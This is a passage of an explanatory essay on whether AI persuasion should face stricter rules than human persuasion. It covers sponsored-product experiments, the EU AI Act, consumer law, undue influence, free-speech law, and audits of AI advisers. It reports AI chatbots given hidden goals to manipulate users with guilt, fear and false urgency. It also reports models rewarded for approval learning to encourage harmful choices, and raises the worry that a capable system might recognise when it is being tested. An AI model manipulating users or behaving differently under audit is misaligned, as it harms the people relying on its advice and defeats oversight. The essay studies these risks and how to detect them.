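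To calculate the detection score, we take the books each participant named as promoted, find the share that really were sponsored, and average those shares across participants, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first, on the search page or in the chatbot, made little difference to how often people picked them, but telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the rate to nearly three times that of the search page. The warning and labels made a difference small enough to be due to chance.

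The experiment had no human bookseller, who might also have been much more persuasive than a search page. The harm was slight, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were about as good, on average, as the rest. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points, though people might mind more if they had been steered to a mediocre product with higher stakes, such as a pension.

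According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. The paper tested four short requests that a user could add when an operator had told a model to favour sponsored products. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. But people have to suspect a recommendation before they think of defending themselves against it, and only 22% of those who talked to Salvi and colleagues' openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot reported any bias.

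### What ordinary persuasion relies on

Ordinary persuasion does not have to meet every condition that makes influence safe. Small children can't match their teacher or leave her class, but they have parents and will grow up. A superhuman persuader that talks privately with millions of people could fail every condition at once.

| Condition | Friend's argument | Teacher of small children | Television advertisement | Superhuman persuader in private |
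|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known role | Yes | Parents know it | Yes | Often unclear |
| Rough equality of ability | Usually | No, but children catch up | No, but its effect is usually small | No |
| Competing voices | Yes | Parents and other teachers | Rivals and critics | None that heard the conversation |
| Freedom to leave | Yes | Very little | Yes | Costly for a dependent user |
| Later correction | Yes | Yes, as children grow up | Usually | Doubtful if the system stays |

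A listener who knows a speaker's role still has to discount the speaker's claims enough to account for it. *Artificial Influence* points out that customers easily recognise an advertiser's claim to have the best product ever as a boast, but may take the same claim seriously from an assistant they trust. Salvi and colleagues' work with labels suggests that people may not discount a chatbot's recommendation enough even when the chatbot's role is printed beside it.

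Tarsney argues that subtle deception has limited power between people because their abilities are similar. It is much easier to take somebody's life savings with outright lies than with carefully selected truths, so a rule against lying prevents much of the worst harm. But a superhuman persuader might do the same harm using only selected truths. *Artificial Influence* notes that an AI can produce many possible replies and use the one most likely to persuade, like a speaker with a team of speechwriters. Unlike a child learning from a teacher, a person listening to such a system has little prospect of catching up with it.

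Rival companies and journalists can see a television advertisement and answer it, but they don't hear an AI's private conversations and so can't answer them, especially if the AI tells each listener something different. There may also be no equally persuasive opponent. Tarsney thinks a political party could gain a significant advantage in an election just by getting a new system a few months before its rivals.

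Someone who switches off the television loses only the programme, but she would lose much more by giving up an assistant that also plans her journeys and answers her letters. Tarsney says he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily route him past particular restaurants or billboards.

Later correction depends on meeting other influences. The children in case 2 will have another teacher in a year or two, whereas an AI companion could stay with them into old age. The number of listeners matters too. A thousand canvassers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but one system can repeat the same mistake to everybody. If it does so just before an irreversible decision, any correction will come too late.

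These protections depend on the setting as much as on the speaker. If an AI publishes an essay under its sponsor's name, readers can stop reading and critics can reply. A human can also remove most of these protections, as a cult leader does when he isolates his followers.

### Reasons for a stricter rule

Tarsney concludes that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. He thinks we tolerate mild deception in one another because it is hard to detect and punish and because the damage is manageable, but AI could make the damage much worse.

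He also quotes three practical reasons from Evans and others' proposal for truthful AI. AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards than humans consistently. People may care less about protecting an AI's right to lie than a human's, and may more readily accept harsh penalties for its lies. Checking compliance could cost much less, because inspectors could monitor AI more closely and automate part of the work.

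Tarsney's example of a car advertisement shows how the two standards might differ. A manufacturer may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Under a stricter rule, an AI adviser helping someone choose a car would have to mention both awards. This would hardly burden the adviser, but people who had to defend every omission to an inspector might become afraid to talk.

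But Evans and others' second reason supports a ban on lying much better than a limit on persuasion. Outside fiction and a few acts of kindness, hardly anyone benefits from a chatbot's freedom to lie, whereas many people could benefit from a sound argument that only a chatbot had thought of.

### Whom a stricter rule would silence

An argument made by a machine is no worse than the same argument made by a person. If an AI found a serious flaw in a proposed constitution, a ban on AI persuasion could keep voters from hearing about it. Such a ban would also be almost impossible to confine, because nearly anything can persuade. *Artificial Influence* makes this point and gives the example of Thailand's government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of the country. A ban with no loopholes would have to cover a large share of all AI.

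A stricter rule could avoid much of this loss by restricting how an AI delivers an argument instead of which conclusions it may reach. The AI could publish the flaw it had found, so that the constitution's supporters could reply. In private conversations, it could mention both the flaw and their best reply. Tarsney similarly suggests attaching relevant context to AI-generated statements instead of banning the misleading ones, which he calls "minimal paternalism". He admits that this changes the usual idea of free debate, in which speakers choose what to leave out and listeners choose what to ignore. He thinks every AI-generated statement should carry critical notes, because it would be much more worrying if officials attached them only to opinions they disliked.

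People also speak through AI. A man who writes poorly may ask a chatbot to turn his notes into a letter to his council, and a rule for all AI-generated text would restrict him more than a neighbour who writes well. A fairer rule would depend on whether a person chose the message and takes responsibility for it. The man does both when he reads and signs his letter. Nobody does so when a campaign's AI holds a million separate conversations, and Tarsney warns that such a system could mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing or intending it. Many cases fall in between, such as an activist who glances at 5,000 personalised letters before sending them. Any limit on how many messages one person may sign would be arbitrary, but it would prevent one person from signing messages to an entire electorate.

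The honest tutor in case 6 is harder to accommodate. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants, studied an AI that asked people to set out arguments about disputed American policies. In the first, on gun restrictions related to mental health, people with extreme views became more moderate than those who wrote down their reflections or only had an AI correct their grammar. In the second, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views also moderated them and gave more money across party lines. People who used the AI to set out arguments felt as much in charge of their own thinking as those in the comparison groups. A cap on how far an AI may change people's views could forbid this kind of help.

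The results do not prove that the AI was a good influence. A moderate view is not always better than an extreme one, and people often fail to notice when something is steering them. The effects were also strongest among participants who were less sure of themselves and more inclined to follow political leaders, a pattern one might also expect from manipulation. The case for allowing such a tutor would be stronger if its owner had no stake in the subject and outsiders could inspect its questions. Pupils should also be able to take their work to a different tutor.

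A stricter rule for AI might also protect the advantage of people who already have influence. A newspaper owner or a famous preacher can reach millions without AI, while a tenants' group with no money might need a chatbot to make its case well. *Artificial Influence* adds that if regulators barred companies from some persuasive systems, the power to persuade could shift to governments and criminals. But having no rule would not equalise influence, because rich organisations could buy more persuasion. If the strictest duties applied only to systems that advise people privately, the tenants could still publish whatever their chatbot helped them write. Those duties would also have to bind government chatbots, since a government has more to gain than most advertisers from what its citizens believe.

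## How existing law separates manipulation from persuasion

The law already holds some speakers to stricter standards than others. A solicitor whose client gives her a house may have to explain how the gift came about, while a friend usually doesn't. A company can't say some things in an advertisement that a candidate can say in a speech. Legislators and judges drew these lines without agreeing on what manipulation is. Most of their tests combine a rough description of a bad method with something easier to establish, such as a loss of money or a relationship of trust.

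### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans marketing, deploying or using an AI system that meets three conditions. First, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Second, the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, the distortion must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each condition, but the guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

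The Commission's first draft of the Act covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament added the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines interpret even "subliminal" broadly. Besides hidden images and masked sounds, it includes misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. On a broad reading, this covers the adviser in case 5, but also much ordinary writing.

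The guidelines define manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice, but this definition doesn't specify what undermines autonomy. According to the guidelines, these techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. An influence can qualify even if the person notices it, provided they can't control or resist it, so the Act doesn't apply only to hidden influence. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Together, the three categories include elements of nearly every philosophical account of manipulation, and a regulator can use whichever category fits the case.

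The European Commission does not read "purposefully" in the ban as requiring anyone to have planned the manipulation. The ban can still apply if a system picked up manipulation from its training data, or learned it because human raters rewarded it, as the simulated users did in experiments by Williams and colleagues. It does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions against any serious harm that was likely. The Commission makes a similar exception for chatbots that make things up, if the company has warned users, added safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. These exceptions are useful to an inspector because a company's precautions leave records more often than its intentions do.

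The Commission bases its interpretation of material distortion partly on consumer law. An authority need not prove that a technique changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to. The authority usually considers the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets. This hypothetical person is reasonably well informed and observant, and courts use their own judgement to decide how he or she would react. But if a system tailors its approach to each user, an authority may consider how it affected a particular person. This partly addresses the concern that an average can hide serious effects on a few people.

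The condition about informed decisions would be harder to apply to a superhuman persuader. Under the guidelines, a person needs to understand her options, their risks, and the AI system's possible effects on her behaviour to make an informed decision. Like a test of hidden influence, this requirement would count against both the honest tutor in case 6 and a manipulator, so telling them apart would depend on the other two conditions.

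Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion, by contrast, is transparent, respects the person's autonomy, and may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Companies can comply partly by disclosing what their systems are and what they can do. The European Commission also says that visibly labelling chatbots reduces the risk of harmful effects on people's opinions. Experiments give this claim little support, since labels hardly changed how far people's views moved in the studies by Gallegos and colleagues and in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A footnote in the guidelines does acknowledge that deception may sometimes distort behaviour despite a notice, and that the ban could then still apply.

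### Why the AI Act asks for significant harm

The harm condition does the most to exempt ordinary persuasion. An AI-generated soft drink advertisement may play on feelings that the viewer hardly notices, but buying a soft drink is not a significant harm. The guidelines mention physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To judge its severity, authorities should consider how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Examples include a well-being chatbot that causes a heart attack by pushing users to exercise without rest or water, and a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, which could contribute to suicidal behaviour.

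The harm in Case 4 falls somewhere below that. If the user loses an hour's sleep to the chatbot one night, he has probably not suffered significant harm. If he loses an hour every night for a year, he may have, because the European Commission counts cumulative effects and brief harms that recur often.

Article 5(1)(b) deals separately with systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm. It does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, since the vulnerability has already reduced that ability. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI toy uses praise and digital rewards to get children to climb furniture and handle sharp objects. The teacher in case 2 uses much the same method, but differs from the toy because she encourages honesty, which doesn't injure anyone.

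A regulator could not use this part of the Act for the man in case 4, because the guidelines do not count loneliness as a vulnerability. Their reasons are that anybody may experience it and that it is not a social or economic situation. They suggest using Article 5(1)(a) instead, which requires proof that the system used a manipulative technique. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as vulnerabilities, so the line depends on whether people belong to a group that officials can identify, not on how easy they are to influence.

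A law that requires harm may not guarantee free deliberation, because steering people may not cause any of the recognised kinds of harm. Suppose an AI persuades a million people to support its owner's constitution by telling each of them only the facts that favour it, and nobody becomes ill or poorer as a result. The guidelines mention wider damage to society, but mainly as something that may accompany harm to individuals. They also say that lasting or irreversible harm will typically be significant. That would matter a great deal for lock-in if an authority first accepted that losing control of one's institutions is a harm.

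The Commission is unlikely to encourage such a bold reading. The guidelines say that authorities should interpret these bans narrowly because the fines are so severe. A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law has a much lower threshold for harm but a much narrower scope. Since 2005, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has applied to traders dealing with consumers, whether or not they use AI. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes the directive as combining a general ban on unfair practices, rules against misleading acts and omissions, restrictions on aggressive practices, and a blacklist of practices that are always banned. The rules on misleading customers treat manipulation as a failure to follow the truth, and those on aggression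 treat it as pressure or the exploitation of weakness. The EU's top court has held that even accurate information can mislead through the way a trader presents it. An adviser that sold investment funds by selecting true facts could therefore break the law.

Ordinary advertising remains legal because the directive expressly allows exaggerated claims that nobody is meant to take literally. It also assesses most practices by their effect on an average consumer, who understands the purpose of advertising.

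In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act that would apply directly in all member states. The European Parliament and the Council may still change the proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A similarly worded rule already applies to online platforms, but the new one would cover every trader with a website or app.

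A blacklist would make a definition of "manipulate" much less necessary. A leaked draft named ten designs, according to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, which summarised a Euronews report. These included repeatedly pressing consumers to change a choice they had already made, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and sending false notifications that somebody had contacted the user. Authorities would not have to prove harm each time. The Commission could also add designs to the list without new legislation, which would help it keep up with new forms of manipulation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in shops.

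Two smaller changes matter for companion apps. The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony and colleagues note, so a chatbot that keeps a user from leaving has influenced the kind of decision that consumer law protects. The proposal's test of vulnerability also includes any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Grief or severe loneliness might qualify, though a court would have to decide how severe the loneliness must be.

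For addictive design, the Commission chose a weaker remedy. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) reports that traders would have to let adults switch off certain features, including those that simulate interpersonal relations, and could not offer these features to minors at all. Companion apps sell a simulated relationship, so users could escape a companion's pleading only by giving up the companion. Some members of the European Parliament dislike the approach more generally. One of them, Kathleen Van Brempt, argues in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an off switch leaves the responsibility with users, when the design's whole purpose is to undermine their choice.

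China addresses companion services more directly in rules that took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have banned services from setting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from obstructing users who want to leave. An inspector can test for obstruction by saying goodbye to the service and reading its reply. The rule on emotional traps is harder to apply because somebody has to decide which decisions are unreasonable, and a government that controls political debate is poorly suited to judge that.

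The Digital Fairness Act's rule for AI shopping agents comes closest to case 5. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), if the company behind an agent is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, Article 26 requires the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The rule targets hidden influence and depends on a single fact that an inspector can find in the company's accounts. It may not be enough to protect the consumer, since Salvi and colleagues found that a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little clear difference to what people chose. It also covers only software that can make contracts for its user, so it may not cover an adviser that only gives recommendations.

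The proposal also leaves out a promising general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. The published article bans advertisements based on profiling only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or where the trader uses sensitive data such as health or religion.

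### Influence that calls for an explanation

English law's test for undue influence hardly describes manipulation. Under this doctrine, a court can cancel a gift or contract if someone obtained consent to it by misusing their influence over the other person. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. It dealt with eight appeals. In each, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence. Lord Nicholls gave the main speech, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal still regarded it as the most authoritative, according to 33 Bedford Row's *Undue Influence*.

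Lord Nicholls wrote that influence is undue when the consent it produces "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and he thought it impossible to be more precise. Judges had used words such as trust, reliance, dependence, vulnerability and domination to describe it, and he found each word useful but none adequate for every case. Some cases involve threats or other open pressure. In others, one person trusts another to look after her affairs and he puts his own interests first, perhaps without any particular act of persuasion that a witness could describe.

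Without a definition of undue influence, the court relies on rules about who must produce evidence. The person complaining must normally prove her case. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her affairs, and that ordinary motives do not readily explain the transaction, the court will infer undue influence unless he produces evidence against it. In *Bainbrigge v. Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his debts. There was no direct evidence that he had pressured them. The judge held that the circumstances required an explanation from the father, who never came to court, and the children won.

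The complainant's task is easier still in some relationships. The law presumes that a parent has influence over a child, a solicitor over a client, and a doctor over a patient, and nobody can rebut this. It does not presume that the influence was improper, so the complainant must still show a transaction that calls for explanation. This requirement keeps the doctrine from reaching ordinary gifts and payments. The House of Lords observed that the law would deserve ridicule if it treated as suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent, or every patient's agreement to pay a reasonable fee. The more the transaction disadvantages the weaker party, the better the explanation has to be.

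The doctrine also allows ordinary exaggeration. Lord Nicholls warned judges not to treat it too readily as misrepresentation when a hopeful husband overstates his business's prospects a little. It is more serious if he gives his wife an inaccurate account of the loan, or puts his own interests above hers when she relies on him for the family's major financial decisions.

A court that follows this approach does not have to identify a technique, establish what anyone was thinking or decide what the children should have done with their money. This makes the approach attractive when the persuader is an AI whose methods nobody can reconstruct. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every night for two years and then gives its maker £50,000. No judge could work out which of hundreds of thousands of sentences persuaded him. But if the judge accepted that trusting the chatbot amounted to trusting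 the company, the company, which has the records, would have to explain why he gave it so much.

Independent advice can help to rebut the inference, but it does not settle the matter. A solicitor can make sure that a client understands what she is signing, but she may still sign because of someone else's influence over her. Tests of understanding are a weak safeguard for early agreements about the long-run future for the same reason. The House of Lords also knew that the advice could be poor. Counsel for the wives argued that solicitors' advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew this, and that the whole system was a charade.

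The Lords nevertheless kept the system, for practical reasons that would apply equally to AI. A bank cannot investigate what a husband says to his wife at home. If solicitors had to certify that no undue influence had occurred, they would have to ask every wife intrusive and expensive questions, usually without getting a clear answer. So whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that someone explains the practical consequences to her clearly. These steps are meant to reduce the risk of abuse, not to detect it. An equivalent for AI might require advice from an outsider before anyone acts on a system's recommendation to make a large gift or an irrevocable commitment. A second chatbot trained on similar data would not be very independent, since Hewitt and colleagues found that six leading models pushed opinions in very similar ways.

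The doctrine's main limitation is that it applies only to transactions. Giving away a house calls for an explanation, but changing one's mind about a constitution does not, because people often do that for ordinary reasons. An auditor could instead look for shifts in opinion across large groups that do call for an explanation. If regular users of one assistant moved sharply towards a policy that benefited its owner, while comparable people did not, the owner could have to explain why. The remedy of returning what was given would be harder to adapt, because a court can't return secret votes to the people who cast them.

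| Case | EU AI Act, Article 5 | EU consumer law | Undue influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friend's open argument | Outside it | Outside it | Allowed |
| 2. Teacher's praise and repetition | Outside it | Usually outside it | Outside it, without a transaction |
| 3. Soft-drink advertisement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4. "Lonely" companion chatbot | Forbidden only if significant harm is likely | Unclear now; stricter under the proposal | Matters only if he gives or signs something |
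| 5. Adviser who selects true facts | Forbidden only if it deceives and serious harm is likely | Forbidden if it misleads a buyer | The owner may have to explain a suspicious transaction |
| 6. Far abler tutor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the pupil makes an odd gift |

None of the three does much about an adviser that steers people's politics without causing them any loss. This is partly deliberate, because courts have the most reason to refuse governments such powers over political speech, which is also where governments have the most reason to want them.

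### Limits from free-speech law

American courts protect persuasion even when it is very effective. Drug companies used pharmacy records to learn what each doctor prescribed, so that their sales staff could tailor their pitches. Vermont restricted this use, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The Court reasoned that if the marketing affected prescriptions, that was because doctors found it persuasive, and that the fear that speech might persuade people was not a lawful ground for suppressing it. A cap on how far an AI may change people's opinions would conflict with that reasoning.

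The Court has also protected influence that would count as manipulative under several accounts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), civil-rights activists in Mississippi had written down the names of people who broke a boycott of white merchants and read them out at meetings. The Court held that speech remains protected even if it embarrasses people or pressures them into acting. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, because a statement does not lose protection merely by being false. Two years later, a federal appeals court rejected Minnesota's ban on knowingly false statements about ballot questions. Even deliberate lies therefore have some protection in a referendum on a permanent constitution, where a guarantee against manipulation would be most needed.

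Advertising has less protection than political speech. Under *Central Hudson*, a Supreme Court decision from 1980, the government may ban misleading commercial speech. To restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, it must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. An American legislature could therefore restrict an AI that misleads people to sell investment funds much more easily than one that misleads them to promote a political programme, though people who study lock-in tend to worry more about the political case.

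Requiring disclosure is usually easier than banning speech, since courts allow governments to make advertisers state purely factual and uncontroversial information. But judges have had trouble deciding what is purely factual. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected a set of graphic warnings for cigarette packets, partly because the images were meant to provoke emotion. In 2024 another appeals court accepted a later set, with different images, as factual. Both courts faced a question that also divides philosophers, which is whether showing a smoker a frightening photograph of a diseased lung informs him or manipulates him.

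Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit from a mother whose son had died after using Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that it was. But even if a chatbot has no speech rights, its users may have a right to receive its output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so its ruling did not depend on whether a foreign government had any.

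Other democracies allow more regulation. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The ban exists largely to stop rich groups from buying more influence over public debate than others can afford. It covers honest and dishonest advertisements, so nobody has to decide which ones manipulate. It restricts a costly and powerful medium but leaves people free to make the same arguments elsewhere. A rule against political persuasion in private AI conversations would work in much the same way if it allowed the same arguments in public.

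### A right not to be manipulated

Some human-rights lawyers look for protection in freedom of thought instead. International law guarantees it absolutely, so a government can't justify violating it by pointing to security or public order, as it sometimes can with restrictions on speech. In a 2021 report to the General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote that this freedom includes protection against impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. It is hard to define which alterations are impermissible. Since nothing can outweigh an absolute right, a court would have to define the right's scope very narrowly or risk forbidding ordinary argument, which also alters people's thoughts.

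In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for a right to mental self-determination. They distinguished interventions that act directly on the brain, such as secretly administered drugs, from those that reach the mind through the senses, such as speech, and argued that the law should be much stricter about direct interventions. This is a version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason, and it has the same strength and weakness. It protects conversation very well, but that protection also covers an AI that manipulates someone through conversation.

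Cass Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. Sunstein doubts that anyone can define manipulation exactly, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for law, which can begin with the worst cases. EU consumer law supports his view, since it has regulated unfair practices for two decades with a general standard and a list of examples. English courts have applied *Etridge* for even longer without a precise definition of undue influence.

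But that record comes mostly from disputes over money, where an honest trader facing a vague rule pays for some legal advice and perhaps loses a few sales. A vague rule about political persuasion could make people afraid to argue, and American courts often strike down unclear restrictions on speech for that reason. An approximate definition also works best when persuaders stay well away from the boundary because they don't know where it is, but an AI that can try thousands of approaches could find the boundary and stay just inside it. A guarantee that covered politics would be safer if it were triggered by something other than a message's wording, such as a hidden payment, or a relationship of trust followed by a decision that nobody can readily explain.

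## Enforcing the rule against a persuader more able than its judges

Inspectors can find a hidden payment in a company's accounts. When there is no payment, they have to judge an AI system from what it said, how its developer trained and instructed it, and how people changed after using it. All three are harder to interpret when the system is more capable than the inspectors.

### Looking for manipulation in the words

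*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets round or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation always does some harm, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation even if it doesn't change her mind. The researchers therefore measured separately how often the model used manipulative techniques and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

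Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, while in others they gave it the goal without specifying techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

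In the policy conversations, another language model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, maligning other people, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had the goal but no such instructions.

Using these techniques more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped only in strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. They made more difference on health, where the manipulative version was better than the other at reversing people's preferences. The model tended to persuade less when it appealed to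 fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the model may have turned to guilt because people were already resisting.

If the pattern holds, a system trained purely to persuade might stop using guilt and fear without any rule against them. An inspector who counted such techniques would see an improvement, even though the system had become more persuasive. The eight techniques also don't include selecting true facts, as the adviser does in case 5. The researchers gave one-sided information to everyone, including the people who read the cards, so the experiments couldn't measure the effect of that selection.

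Users might protect themselves if they could see manipulative techniques as they occurred. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that labels manipulative replies during a conversation. Their 488 American participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and it secretly tried to steer them towards harmful choices, such as risky financial decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels showing whether a reply used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might work and what hidden aim it could serve.

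Without the interface, participants moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. That effect is much larger than most warnings have had, perhaps because the labels pointed to particular sentences. But the experiment tested all the features together, so it can't show whether people needed the labels or only needed to know the AI's aim. If knowing the aim was enough, a rule requiring its disclosure would provide most of the protection without anyone having to recognise a technique.

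The labels were also accurate because the AI had to write down its technique and aim before each reply, and the interface read this plan. This would not apply outside the experiment. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model doing the same job scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against them, hardly better than guessing.

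Smith and colleagues did not test an honest adviser, so we don't know how much good advice people would have rejected if the interface had mislabelled it. Even with accurate labels, participants did not push back in about 40% of their messages, and they disputed the AI's claims roughly six times as often as its motives. The labels also lowered their opinion of the AI's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice.

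### Banning some goals in training

Since transcripts are poor evidence, a rule could instead forbid developers to train a system by rewarding it for bringing people to a belief chosen in advance. Inspectors would check what the developer rewarded, so they would not have to judge what the system said.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a similar idea, an AI that gives people relevant information but has no preference about what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits our intuitions well, because we worry less about information that changes our minds if nobody chose it for that purpose. But he rejects the idea, arguing that an AI can't explain things well unless it cares whether people understand. An AI that cares about this is trying to change what people believe, and new beliefs often change what they want.

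The objection defeats a ban on caring about beliefs at all, but a narrower ban might survive it. A developer could reward a tutor when its pupil can explain an argument, apply it to a new example and state the best objection to it, whether or not he accepts the conclusion. The honest tutor in case 6 could work under that rule, but a system rewarded only for agreement would break it. The rule would not stop someone from training a tutor to explain a false doctrine very clearly. It also works less well where understanding and agreement can't be separated, since a pupil who rejects the conclusion of a valid proof has usually not understood the proof.

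Developers can also reward a belief without naming it. A system rewarded for sales will tend to make people think well of the product, and models that Williams and colleagues rewarded for approval learned to encourage harmful temptations. To cover such cases, the ban would have to extend to rewards that rise when people agree, buy or stay longer. That would include much ordinary training on users' ratings, so a regulator might apply the wider ban only to systems that advise on politics, health or money.

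Inspectors should also check written instructions, and for more than orders to manipulate. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a model given only a hidden goal still used manipulative techniques, even though it was told not to deceive. An instruction to promote one side is therefore useful evidence, even if it specifies honest methods.

### Changing the facts and the owner's interest

An auditor can test whether advice responds to evidence by giving the adviser invented files with opposite facts. The auditor can learn more by also varying the owner's interest, which should not change an honest adviser's advice.

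Suppose an AI adviser helps people choose between two pension funds, A and B. An auditor writes four versions of the adviser's background information, covering every combination of which fund the evidence favours and which fund pays the adviser's owner a larger commission. The auditor then holds 100 conversations with the adviser under each version and counts how often it recommends A.

| | Owner earns more from A | Owner earns more from B |
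|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours A | 90 | 70 |
| Evidence favours B | 40 | 20 |

Changing the evidence from B to A raises the average from 30 to 80, so the adviser responds to evidence. But changing the commission from B to A also raises it, from 45 to 65. Those 20 points are the owner's influence, and the auditor can measure them without knowing anything about pensions or deciding whether any sentence was manipulative. An adviser that scored 80 across the top row and 30 across the bottom row would make as many mistakes, but they would not favour its owner. Unlike the truth-sensitivity ratio, this measure needs no human participants, because it depends only on what the adviser recommends.

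Auditors can use the same method on some political questions. An auditor can't establish which of two constitutions is better, but can check whether an AI rates one of them more highly when the AI's owner would gain power under it. The auditor should also compare which facts the replies mention, since the AI could recommend the same constitution every time but argue for it much more forcefully when its owner stood to gain.

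This works best when the system learns its owner's interest from instructions that the auditor can rewrite. If the preference comes from training, rewriting them may have no effect, and the auditor will need another version trained without that preference.

A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested. Tarsney suggests giving untrusted systems little information about their surroundings, running them through thousands of simulated situations, and wiping their memory after each one. This is practical before release but harder once an assistant is in use. Its owner then wants it to remember its users and follow the news, although an auditor could run the tests on a separate copy.

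Auditors will sometimes need to measure effects on people too, and they can't assume that a result applies to another subject or country. Akbulut and colleagues found Gemini most effective on investments and least effective on health. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A regulator in Delhi would learn very little about medical advice from a certificate based on American conversations about policy.

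### What developers already promise

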